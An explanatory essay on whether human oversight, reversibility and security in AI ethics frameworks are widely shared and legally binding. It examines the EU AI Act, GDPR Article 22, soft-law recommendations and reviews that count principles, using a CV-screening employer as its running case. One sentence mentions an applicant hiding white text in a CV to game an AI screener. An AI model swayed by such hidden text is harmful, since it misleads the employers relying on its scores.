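# Human Oversight, Reversibility and Security in AI Ethics Frameworks: How Widely They Are Shared and Whether They Bind

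## The principles, the documents and the kinds of legal force

AI ethics frameworks are documents in which a public body, a company or an association sets out principles for developing and using artificial intelligence. A principle is a general standard that states an aim but leaves open exactly what anyone must do. European and international bodies have published many such documents since 2017. Human oversight and security recur in them, and reversibility does too, but less often. Almost none of the documents are laws, which raises the question of whether anyone has to follow them.

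Privacy Company's *Rise against the machine* (2022) describes the case of someone who tried to open a worker account on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do small online tasks for pay. The applicant soon received an automated rejection email that referred to "account review criteria" without naming any of them. The applicant's requests for access to the data were unsuccessful, and the privacy group noyb took the matter to Luxembourg's data protection authority.

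Suppose an ordinary employer likewise buys an AI system that scores each CV against the job description and sends a rejection to everyone below a cut-off. What would the employer have to do to meet the principles of human oversight and reversibility, and does any law require it to do so?

### What the terms mean

Human oversight is people's ability to watch an AI system, understand it adequately, and step in or stop it. For the employer, this means having a recruiter who knows what she can and cannot learn from the scores, reviews the candidates the system rejects, and has the authority to put a candidate back on the list or switch the scoring off. Some documents say "human supervision" or "human control" instead. "Control" is usually the stronger term, since a person can supervise a system without deciding much of what it does.

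Reversibility can mean undoing what an AI system has done, which is how the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) uses the term. If the system rejected a job applicant, the employer would take back the rejection and consider the applicant after all. Reversibility can also mean withdrawing the system itself, so that recruiters go back to reading CVs by hand. An employer may achieve one without the other. It can stop using the software in an afternoon, but it can no longer consider the rejected applicant for that job once somebody else has signed the contract.

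Security means protecting an AI system against attack and misuse. Safety is broader and means avoiding harm in general. If an applicant hides white text in a CV to get a high score from an AI screening system, the employer has a security problem. If the system marks down everyone who took two years off to care for a parent, the employer has a safety problem, even though nobody attacked the system.

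The life cycle of an AI system runs from design and training through use to retirement. The term matters because a duty may cover only one stage. An employer that tests its scoring system carefully before buying it but never checks it again has covered only the early stages.

### Who publishes the documents

Three of the issuers belong to the European Union or worked for it. The European Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how they work in practice. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, adopts most of those laws together with the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent group set up by the Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy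 AI*).

The Council of Europe is an organisation separate from the EU, and larger, that draws up treaties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that agree on common policy standards. UNESCO is the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and the G20, a group of the biggest economies, negotiate joint statements but cannot make law.

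These eight documents come up most often:

| Date | Document | Issuer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2017 | Resolution on Civil Law Rules on Robotics | European Parliament |
| 8 April 2019 | Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | High-Level Expert Group |
| 2019 | Recommendation on AI | OECD |
| 2019 | AI Principles | G20 |
| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | UNESCO |
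| 13 June 2024 | AI Act | European Parliament and Council of the EU |
| 5 September 2024 | Framework Convention on AI (opened for signature) | Council of Europe |
| 8 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI | European Parliament and Council of the EU |

The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

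### What force each kind of document has

Lawyers divide such texts into hard law, which is binding and has legal consequences if breached, and soft law, which creates no legal obligation by itself. A document's title and tone do not reliably show which kind it is.

Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012) sets out the legal force of the EU's own acts. A regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state, so companies must obey it without further national legislation. People can also rely on a regulation in national courts, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, and they can do so against private companies as well as governments. A directive binds member states to a result but leaves the method to them, so each state must write it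 into national law. A decision that names its addressees binds only them. Recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force".

A resolution of the European Parliament is not on that list. Under Article 225 in EUR-Lex's 2016 consolidation of the same treaty, Parliament can ask the Commission for a legislative proposal, by a majority of all its members. If the Commission declines, it must give its reasons. Under the procedure described in *The European Parliament as legislator*, the Commission has three months to reply, and then either makes a proposal within a year or puts one in its work programme for the following year. In the European Parliament's *Time for Parliament to have a direct right of legislative initiative*, members complain that the Commission failed to respond appropriately most of the times Parliament proposed legislation.

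Parliament used this route in 2017, when it requested a directive on civil law rules for robotics. It annexed a charter for the Commission to take into account, including a code of conduct for engineers that Parliament itself labelled voluntary. A principle in the charter would have bound engineers only if the Commission had proposed the directive with that principle in it, Parliament and the Council had adopted it, and each member state had turned it into national law. The High-Level Expert Group had even less power, because a panel of independent experts cannot adopt any EU act.

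Recommendations from international organisations are also soft law. Governments that adhere to the OECD's recommendation take on no legal obligation. Golpayegani and colleagues describe their adherence as a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. The G20's text follows the OECD's and has no more force. UNESCO asked its member states to apply its recommendation voluntarily, and it offered companies "ethical guidance" that they don't have to follow.

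A treaty can bind a government, but usually not through a signature alone, which only signals that the government intends to join. Ratification is the later act by which a state, or the EU, agrees to be bound. Most treaties with many parties take effect only after a minimum number of ratifications. The Framework Convention needs five, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member of the Council, so the convention was not in force. Its entry into force wouldn't change much for the employer with the CV scores, because the EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which is already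 EU law.

The last kind is the company pledge, in which a company publishes its own principles or signs up to someone else's. No legislature has enacted it, and the company can usually rewrite it at will. A customer might get the promise into a contract, or a consumer authority might treat a broken promise as misleading advertising, but then it is the contract or consumer law that binds the company.

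### Five questions

Whether a principle binds a particular person or company comes down to five questions about the text that contains it:

1. Who issued it?
2. Whom does it address?
3. Is the operative word "shall" or "should"?
4. From what date does it apply?
5. Who can enforce it?

A bad answer to any one of these questions leaves the principle without legal force in the case at hand. For the employer's duties, the AI Act gives good answers to most of them. The EU's legislature issued it as a regulation. It covers hiring because its list of high-risk systems includes AI systems for selecting job applicants. High-risk systems are those with uses that the legislature considered risky enough for special duties, or those built into certain regulated products. A ranking tool counts as high-risk even if recruiters are free to override it, according to the guidance in the European Commission's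 *Employment*. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The employer is a deployer, and under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* it "shall" assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Member states must set penalties for breaches.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for hiring systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), before the Omnibus postponed them. Under the amended Article 111, in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the new date come under the Act's high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended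 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline. As the text stands, a private company that installed a scoring system in 2026 could use it to reject applicants indefinitely, with no oversight duty under the AI Act, if the system's design never changed significantly.

An older law already gives the applicant a right. *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, which is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, says a person "shall have the right" to be spared decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious consequences. The GDPR's preamble contains a nearly identical sentence with "should" in place of "shall", and gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. ISW Legal's *Recital 71* notes that the preamble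 helps courts interpret the regulation but is not itself binding, so the applicant's right comes from the "shall" in Article 22.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions to the right in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person's express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Privacy Company doubts that a job applicant can consent freely, given the employer's power. It accepts that a company with thousands of applications might justify an automated first sift as necessary for a contract, provided nothing less intrusive would work. Even then, on its reading, rejected candidates must be able to give their side and have a person review the decision.

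So the employer does owe its applicants some oversight and some chance of reversal today, but only after the rejection has gone out and only if they ask. Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it does not apply if a recruiter weighs the applications and really makes the decision herself. It may still apply if she relies heavily on the ranking. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 where a third party draws strongly on it. A separate bill, which shares the name Digital Omnibus, contained a proposal to cut back Article 22, but according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a first compromise draft among the member states dropped that proposal.

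### Mentioned, understood alike, binding

Three claims about a principle need separate evidence: that many documents mention it, that they use it in the same sense, and that somebody is legally obliged to follow it. Golpayegani and colleagues collected 13 documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. The AI Act is the only regulation among them, so even if all 13 mentioned human oversight, only one of those mentions would be in a law. Eight of the 13 also came from the EU or its expert group, so a good part of the apparent consensus would come from within the EU.

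Documents can also use the same word to mean different things. In the 2017 charter, reversibility means that a robot's user can undo its last actions. The AI Act's oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that a person be able to "disregard, override or reverse" what a high-risk system produces. Someone counting principles could reasonably list both under reversibility, but an engineer could satisfy the charter with an undo function, while the AI Act's rule depends on a person who is able to overrule the system.

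Legal force can come from a text that no such count would include. The GDPR is a data protection law rather than an AI ethics framework, and it dates from 2016, before any of the eight documents in the table. Yet it is the one under which an applicant rejected by software can complain to a regulator today.

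## Reviews that count principles across documents

Lists of principles for intelligent machines are older than the current wave of AI. The European Robotics Research Network announced 13 principles of robot ethics in 2004, according to *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, a 2026 paper on South Korea's list. The number and content of the principles still vary between countries, think tanks and companies. By early 2018, new lists were coming out so often that Jessica Fjeld, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, was accumulating a pile of them. She recalls in *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that she kept noticing the same vocabulary but couldn't tell how similar the documents were, so she wanted a way to measure it.

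Several research teams have counted how often principles appear across AI ethics documents. Their reviews are good evidence that certain words recur, but weaker evidence on human oversight, security and reversibility, because most of the teams never counted these three separately.

### How researchers make the count

To count principles across documents, researchers search for documents, decide which ones qualify, code them, and report the share that mention each principle. Coding means assigning passages to categories, so that a sentence about a right of appeal in one document and a sentence about contesting decisions in another go in the same category. The codebook lists the categories and the words that belong to each.

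Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe in detail how they found 84 AI ethics documents. No database of such documents existed, so they began with four web pages that collected links to them. These gave them 68 candidates, of which 27 qualified after duplicates were removed. They then searched Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", while logged out and with cookies cleared so that their search history would not affect the results. The first 200 results for each phrase yielded 28 more documents. They found another 17 through the reference lists of the documents they already had, and added 12 late finds before they stopped on 23 April 2019.

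To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers then used the ethics literature to sort those tags into thirteen categories. They merged two of these into others, which left eleven principles.

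Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents (87%). Justice and fairness appeared in 68 (81%), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and responsibility in 60 each (71%), and privacy in 47 (56%). The other six each appeared in fewer than half: beneficence (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). A document counts once for every principle it mentions, however briefly.

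The search also closed before most of the important European and international texts existed, though people still quote the review's figures. The 84 documents include the European Parliament's 2017 text on robotics and the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, which came out two weeks before the search closed. The OECD and UNESCO recommendations, the AI Act and the Framework Convention all came later.

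### Later reviews, smaller and larger

Thilo Hagendorff published a review at about the same time, using a short list of prominent documents. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) describe his selection rules in *Worldwide AI Ethics*. He excluded documents more than five years old, documents on robotics or data ethics in general, and documents with a purely national scope, except those from the EU, the United States and China. He also excluded company policies, but kept those of Google, Microsoft, IBM and the engineers' association IEEE because of their media coverage. He found accountability, privacy and justice each in 77% of the documents, and transparency in 68%.

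Corrêa and colleagues count 21 documents in Hagendorff's sample, while *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) gives 22. The percentages, 77% and 68%, fit only a sample of 22 (17 and 15 documents), since no whole number out of 21 produces either figure. In a sample this small, one document changes a principle's share by between four and five percentage points.

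Fjeld and four co-authors published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in January 2020. They limited themselves to 36 documents, partly so that a reader could compare the documents side by side in one chart. They left out texts that only described AI without saying how people ought to use it, and texts about a single application such as facial recognition. They sorted 47 principles into eight themes, and the shares came out higher than in the Zurich review:

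- fairness and non-discrimination: 100%
- privacy: 97%
- accountability: 97%
- transparency and explainability: 94%
- safety and security: 81%
- professional responsibility: 78%
- human control of technology: 69%
- promotion of human values: 69%

Of the 36 documents, 25 (69%) had something on human control and 29 had something on safety or security. This review is the only large one with a heading for human control, so the 69% is the closest available figure to a direct measurement of how widely AI ethics frameworks share that principle. But the sample is small and hand-picked, and its newest document is nearly seven years old.

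In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, more than twice as many documents as Jobin and colleagues had. They started from two public collections, one of 167 documents kept by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and another of 90 called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, then removed duplicates and searched the web for more. Their most frequent principles were much the same as in the earlier reviews, except that the top five now included a combined category of reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, found in 78% of the documents.

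They also recorded what kind of rule each document proposed. They classed 98% of the 200 documents (196) as soft law and found stricter, legally binding regulation in 4.5% (9), so five documents fell into both classes. Governments wrote about 48 of the documents, and 18.7% of those proposed binding rules, which accounts for all nine. Even these nine may not be laws, because a government paper can propose binding rules without enacting any. The review's figures for how widely a principle is shared therefore come almost entirely from texts that nobody has to obey.

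The 2023 article and the 2022 preprint cover the same 200 documents but differ in some details. The preprint lists six languages for the team, and the article omits Chinese, leaving five. The share of documents containing practical tools for putting principles to work is 27% in the preprint but 2% in the article, although the neighbouring figures are identical. That could be a recount or a missing digit. Anyone citing the 2% as evidence that AI ethics documents offer no practical help should first check the team's data.

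### Where oversight, reversibility and security went

Suppose a company's guidelines promise that a rejected job applicant can ask a person to review and reverse the decision. Which principle does this sentence count toward?

Jobin and colleagues put reversibility under justice and fairness, along with "redress", "challenge", "non-discrimination", "diversity" and a dozen other codes. A coder using Fjeld's eight themes would probably put it under human control of technology. Corrêa and colleagues have seventeen principles, none of them named after oversight or reversibility. The closest covers freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty, and they define it partly as preserving people's autonomy when they make decisions with AI. It also includes national technological self-sufficiency, so a coder could count both a ministry that wants domestic chips and a company that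 wants a human reviewer under the same principle.

Readers can learn almost nothing about reversibility from the count of 68 documents that mention justice and fairness. At least one document must have used the idea, because the code exists, but nobody can tell from the total how many did. The Parliament's 2017 charter was in the sample. If the coders gave its undo function for robots the code "reversibility", that function was counted as support for justice.

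Oversight is missing from the Zurich review's results in a different way. It is neither one of the eleven principles nor in the list of codes, although passages about it did turn up in the 84 documents. Jobin and colleagues mention them when discussing transparency, justice and non-maleficence, each time as a means of achieving that principle. The count for freedom and autonomy, 34 of 84, can't be used as a count for oversight, because the documents in that group also include calls for freedom from surveillance and for the freedom to use a preferred platform, and a company can grant both without letting anyone overrule a machine.

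Security is a code under non-maleficence, along with safety, harm, protection, prevention and precaution. Merging categories can raise a score but never lower it. If 40 of 100 documents mention protection against attack, 40 mention safety in general, and 10 of these mention both, the merged category scores 70%. A reader who sees 70% for "safety and security" can't tell that 60 of the documents never mentioned attackers.

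| Review | Documents | Closest category to human oversight | Category that contains security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Freedom and autonomy, 40% | Non-maleficence, 71% |
| Fjeld and co-authors | 36 | Human control of technology, 69% | Safety and security, 81% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | Freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty, 38% of US documents | Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, 78% |

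The three figures for security are all between 71% and 81%, but each covers a different group of principles. The figures for human oversight vary much more, and the difference in category names is enough to explain this. These figures are not evidence that support for human control rose or fell between one review and the next.

Corrêa and colleagues could also miss rare ideas, because they created a new principle only if more than ten documents cited it and it did not fit into an existing one. This is a sensible way to keep a list short, but an idea in ten of the 200 documents (5%) could never get its own entry. Reversibility comes up less often than oversight or security, so such a threshold is more likely to exclude it. It could be absent from the seventeen principles whether ten documents mentioned it or none did.

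Reviews also reuse one another's codebooks. Papademas and colleagues compared ten reviews published between 2018 and 2024. One of them, by Attard-Frost and co-authors, examined 47 guidelines for four principles chosen in advance (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency), so it could not have identified human oversight as a separate principle, however often the guidelines mentioned it. Another, by Laine and co-authors, grouped the terms in 93 articles on AI auditing into eight principles, then added sustainability, dignity and solidarity for completeness, although none of the articles explicitly mentioned them. The resulting eleven principles are the same as those in the Zurich review.

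Papademas and colleagues place human control among the seven most frequent principles across the ten reviews, but they count "human control of technology" and "autonomy" as one principle. In their table, only Fjeld's review has human control as a heading, while three others have autonomy, alone or combined with freedom. They note that their top seven largely match the seven requirements in the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, the first of which is human agency and oversight. The match is partly circular, since the guidelines were among the documents that Jobin and colleagues had coded.

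### Counting with software

Reading hundreds of documents takes months, so some teams have automated part of the work. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe, reviewed 116 documents both by hand and automatically. For the automatic part, Ienca and Vayena turned the codes from their earlier review with Jobin into search patterns. They counted a principle as present if a pattern matched a document even once.

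A search like this is fast and gives the same result every time, but it matches words regardless of context. "Choice" is a code for freedom and autonomy, so a bare pattern for that word would match "our choice of suppliers". "Security" belongs to non-maleficence and "social security" to solidarity, so a document about pensions could score for both unless the pattern for "security" excludes "social security". Ienca and Vayena translated the patterns into German, French, Spanish, Italian and Dutch. They also accepted documents in Greek, but list no Greek patterns.

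They found that no principle was common to all 116 documents and that the five most common principles were the same as in 2019. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because they reused both the codebook and many of the documents. Their comparison of regions is more original. Documents from Council of Europe countries put more weight on solidarity and trust than those from elsewhere and less on beneficence and dignity, while privacy, justice and fairness varied least. They excluded legislation and documents from intergovernmental and supranational organisations, so their results do not cover the OECD, UNESCO or the EU's own institutions.

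A search can also count mentions instead of documents. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, counted mentions in texts from the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE. In the EU texts, for example, cross-border data flows made up 32.6% of the mentions that Du classified under global considerations. This kind of percentage measures something different from those in the table above. If one long regulation mentions oversight 60 times and nine short declarations never mention it, oversight may rank first by mentions even though only one document in ten contains it.

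Topic modelling goes a step further, since the researchers do not supply a list of categories at all. The software looks for groups of sentences that seem to be about the same thing, and people name the groups afterwards. Golpayegani and colleagues used a program called BERTopic, which works roughly like this:

1. It turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
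2. It shortens the lists and groups together the sentences whose numbers lie close to each other.
3. It picks out the words that are typical of each group.
4. A person reads those words and gives the group a label.

The third step gives more weight to words that are distinctive of a group than to words that are common everywhere. The program multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the group by log(1 + A/f), where A is the average number of words per group and f is the number of times the word occurs in all groups together. For example, if the average group has 1,000 words and "oversight" occurs 20 times in one group and 25 times overall, its weight in that group is 20 × log(41), or about 74. If "system" also occurs 20 times in that group but 400 times overall, its weight is only 20 × log(3.5), or about 25. The person who labels the group will see "oversight" near the top of the list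 and will probably call the group "human oversight".

Topic modelling avoids the problem of a codebook that leaves no room for oversight, but labelling the topics still requires human judgement. Two members of the team, one an expert in law and the other in computer science, agreed on 100 labels for the EU documents and 58 for the rest, of which 26 were the same. Those 26 are 45% of the non-EU labels, 26% of the EU labels, and 20% of the 132 different labels. All three percentages are correct, so a writer could choose the one that suits the argument. The overlap would probably have been larger if the team had used broader labels, such as "rights" instead of "human rights" and "workers' rights".

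### What the 2026 review coded by hand

Golpayegani and colleagues also had a legal researcher code six of their 13 documents by hand. The researcher found 75 concepts, 18 of which (24%) appeared in all six documents. That overlap is fairly high, because at most 30 concepts could have appeared in all six. According to the team's table, the Framework Convention has the fewest concepts, with 30.

The article contradicts itself about which six documents these were. Its method section and its table of results both list the AI Act, the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines, the OECD and UNESCO recommendations and the G20's statement. The sixth document is a United Nations report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in the method section, but the Framework Convention in the table. This matters for human oversight because the table lists oversight as a key concept in only two documents, the AI Act and the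 convention. If the researcher really coded the UN report, only the AI Act is left, and the ceiling of 30 no longer applies.

Many of the 75 key concepts in the table, such as "stakeholders", "economy" and "innovation", are not principles. Two documents can share all three and still differ on whether a person must be able to stop an AI system.

The team's most useful result may be that accountability, a core principle for the High-Level Expert Group, appears less often in later EU documents, including the AI Act, where terms such as compliance and enforcement have replaced it. A count of mentions would therefore show accountability declining in the same years that the EU began to make companies legally answerable for their AI systems. Legislators use different words from ethicists, so a count based on the vocabulary of ethics will tend to miss the texts with the most legal force.

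### One document, one vote

All these percentages give each document the same weight. The 200 documents reviewed by Corrêa and colleagues include a volume of a comic-book series on data ethics, which counts as much as a national AI strategy. They argue that anyone describing what people around the world think about AI should collect as many viewpoints as possible, and they accuse the earlier reviewers of filtering by popularity. Their approach is reasonable for a survey of opinion. Hagendorff's preference for prominent documents makes more sense for finding out which principles have a chance of becoming law, even if media coverage is a rough guide to prominence.

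Giving each document equal weight also favours organisations that publish a lot. Of the 13 documents that Golpayegani and colleagues collected, eight are from the EU: four texts by the High-Level Expert Group, the AI Act and three texts that accompany it. The other five come from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. A principle that appeared in all eight EU documents and nowhere else would score 8 out of 13, or 62%, and could be called a majority view. It would score only 1 out of 6, or 17%, if the count were by issuing body.

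Conversely, a principle that all five other bodies endorse and the EU ignores would score 38% by document and 83% by issuing body. But counting by body gives the EU, which has hundreds of millions of citizens and can pass laws, the same weight as the G20, and it counts UNESCO separately from the United Nations, to which it belongs. A review could easily report both figures.

The Zurich review has similar clusters. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, appears three times in the list of 84 documents, once for each of its reports from 2016 to 2018. IBM, Microsoft and Intel appear twice each. The IEEE also appears twice, for successive versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*. A principle that is in both versions counts as two documents in agreement.

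Organisations also copy from each other. The G20 copied from the OECD, and both texts are among the six that Golpayegani and colleagues say they coded by hand. Finding a principle in both is good evidence that the G20 governments were willing to sign up to it, but poor evidence that the two groups reached it independently. Agreement among the reviews calls for the same caution, because they share sources. Ienca and Vayena started from the collections of Jobin's team and Fjeld's team. The ten reviews that Papademas and colleagues compared cover 612 documents and articles in total, but the number of different ones must be lower.

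### Would another coder get the same result?

Coding involves judgement. One reader may count "AI should support human decisions" as a call for human oversight, while another finds it too vague. The standard test is to have two people code the same documents separately and compare their results. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each read the same 50 documents and record whether each one mentions human oversight. Both find it in 30 documents, and neither finds it in 10. Only Anna finds it in 5, and only Ben finds it in the other 5. They agree on 40 of the 50 documents, or 80%.

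But each of them said yes to 35 documents, or 70%. Two people who said yes at random 70% of the time would both say yes to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the documents and both say no to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They would agree on 58% without reading a word. Kappa compares the agreement beyond luck with the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so Anna and Ben's agreement was about halfway between the two. Yet if each of them wrote a review, both would report that 70% of the documents mention human oversight, even though they disagree about ten documents. Both found oversight in 60% of the documents, and at least one of them found it in 80%.

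The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when a principle is rare. Suppose Anna and Ben now look for reversibility in 50 documents. Both find it in 2, neither finds it in 40, and each finds it in 4 where the other does not. Their raw agreement rises to 84%. But because each says yes only 12% of the time, they would agree on about 79% of the documents by chance, and kappa falls to 0.24. Both would report that 12% of the documents mention reversibility, though they would agree on only two of the documents that do.

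None of the three teams whose coding is described above reports a kappa. Jobin and colleagues say they used two researchers to guard against subjective bias, but only one did the first round of tagging, so the other would not have seen any passage the first overlooked. Corrêa and colleagues divided the documents among the team, then had one member go through all 200 again to apply the same standard to each. They took doubtful cases to the whole team. This makes the coding consistent, but any quirk in that one member's judgment affects the entire data set. Golpayegani and colleagues had one person code all six documents, so there was no second coding to compare it with.

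Corrêa and colleagues offer a different remedy by publishing their data. They complain that no earlier team released its data in a form that would let others repeat the work. With their files, a sceptic can look up how each document words a principle and recode the documents. Golpayegani and colleagues have also published their documents and code. For human oversight and reversibility, the shared data are more useful than any of the published percentages, because someone could recode the same documents with a separate code for each principle.

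### Whose documents get into the count

None of these samples is random, because they include only documents that the researchers could find and read, so the usual margins of error do not apply. Jobin and colleagues searched Google with six phrases, all in English, and they acknowledge that this may have tilted the sample towards English results. Of their 84 documents, 20 come from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, together 40%. No African or South American country has a document of its own in the list.

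Their figures for Europe also need careful reading. They count 19 documents from the EU, of which 6 come from EU institutions and 13 from member states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain). None comes from a country that joined the EU in 2004 or later. The total excludes the United Kingdom's 14 documents, although the country was still a member when the search ended. It also includes, among the six from EU institutions, a charter on AI in the courts from the Council of Europe, which is a separate organisation. Adding the British documents and removing the charter would give the EU 32, well ahead of the United States.

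The reviews acknowledge most of these limits. Jobin and colleagues say they tested their search method before using it and kept the search terms broad, and they warn that richer countries are shaping the debate more than others. Corrêa and colleagues tried to solve the problem by collecting more documents and adding Portuguese and Spanish to the languages, but this helped only a little. They found seven documents from Latin America, one from India and one from all of Africa. They concede that they could not escape the earlier result even with more than twice as many documents.

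The reviewers suspect they were looking for the wrong kind of document. By a count they cite, 17 of the African Union's 55 member states have data protection and privacy laws, and Mauritius has published a national AI strategy.

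## What the documents say about human oversight

"Oversight" can mean a recruiter rereading one rejected CV or a government agency inspecting every company that sells CV-scoring software. A review that counts principles would record either as support for oversight, although they would affect the rejected applicant in very different ways.

### Three meanings of oversight

People who oversee AI may be doing any of three things:

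- reviewing a single decision, as when a recruiter reads a rejected application and can put the candidate back on the list
- stopping or overriding a system, as when the head of recruitment notices that the software is rejecting almost everyone and switches it off
- supervising AI from outside, as when a public authority inspects the software or a parliament decides where employers may use it

Each of these can exist without the others. For example, a recruiter who can overturn any rejection may be unable to switch the system off, and a regulator that can fine the employer may never look at an individual application.

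Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, makes a similar distinction. He uses "human oversight" only for direct involvement in reviewing, validating or overruling a system's outputs in individual cases. He calls audits, review boards and supervisory authorities institutional oversight, which may include some human oversight but extends well beyond it.

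### Delegation, and three models of oversight

In March 2018, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the European Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. The statement borrows the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. Under this idea, people keep the final say over what a machine does, and so bear the moral responsibility for it. The statement applies the idea well beyond weapons. It says that people should be able to choose "whether, when and how" to delegate decisions to a machine. It also says that systems should be transparent and predictable enough for users to intervene, or terminate the system, if they think morality requires it.

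In the hiring case, though, the user is the employer, so the applicant can't terminate anything. The group wrote that meaningful human intervention must be possible in matters that concern human beings, and that nobody should manage people like objects or data. But it didn't specify whether a review after the rejection is enough. It also asked whether people working alongside such machines would become moral "crumple zones", put there just to absorb liability. A recruiter who signs off 400 rejections a day without reading them would fit that description.

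A year later, the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines offered three approaches under the requirement of human agency and oversight. They are easiest to tell apart with an example in which the employer receives 2,000 applications for a graduate scheme.

The EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI describe human-in-the-loop oversight as a person's ability to intervene in every decision the system makes, but state that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. In hiring, for example, a recruiter would approve each rejection before it goes out. Reviewing 2,000 applications at three minutes each would take 100 hours.

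With a human on the loop, people intervene while the system is being designed and then monitor it in operation. The recruiters would help decide which qualifications earn points, then check the weekly figures without reading most of the rejected CVs. They would step in if the software began rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.

With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it. The head of personnel might rule out scoring for apprenticeships, let recruiters override a score, or decide not to use the software at all.

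Whoever applies the guidelines chooses among the three based on the system's use and its risks. The less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. An employer could therefore follow the guidelines whether it has a person check every rejection or none. The expert group also wanted public enforcers to be able to exercise oversight within their mandates, so its guidelines cover all three meanings under one heading.

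### "At any time" and "when needed"

The wording of the European Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI ethics changed during drafting. The earlier draft in Statewatch's *European Parliament* covered all AI, robotics and related technologies. Developers and users were always to respect human agency and oversight, and to "allow the retrieval of human control at any time".

The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the version that the legal affairs committee sent to the full Parliament, is narrower. It applies this demand only to high-risk technologies. It also changes "oversight" to "democratic oversight" and requires that people be able to regain control "when needed" instead of at any time.

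Part of the package kept the phrase "at any time". The law firm Burges Salmon summarised the adopted proposals as requiring that high-risk AI allow human oversight at any time. Together, the two phrases describe a system that people can always oversee but can take back control of only when there is a need. The committee's paragraph does not specify whether the recruiter, her employer or a regulator decides when that is. The European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) is more specific about systems that fail to comply with their stated safety features, which should allow temporary deactivation to restore safe functionality.

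The committee's text also specifically covers rejected job applicants, which few of these documents do. It says employers should tell applicants in writing when they use AI in recruitment, and explain how to request a human review "to have an automated decision reversed". Member states should guarantee an impartial human review of all claims that an algorithmic system has violated someone's rights, whether a company or a public body used the system. The text also calls for a national authority in each state to monitor high-risk AI.

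### The OECD, UNESCO and China

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) assigns human oversight to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's life cycle, including those that deploy or operate it. Under the wording adopted in May 2024, they should put in place safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight", which should suit the context and reflect what is technically possible at the time. Because "such as" makes oversight an example, an organisation could argue that it had chosen a different safeguard.

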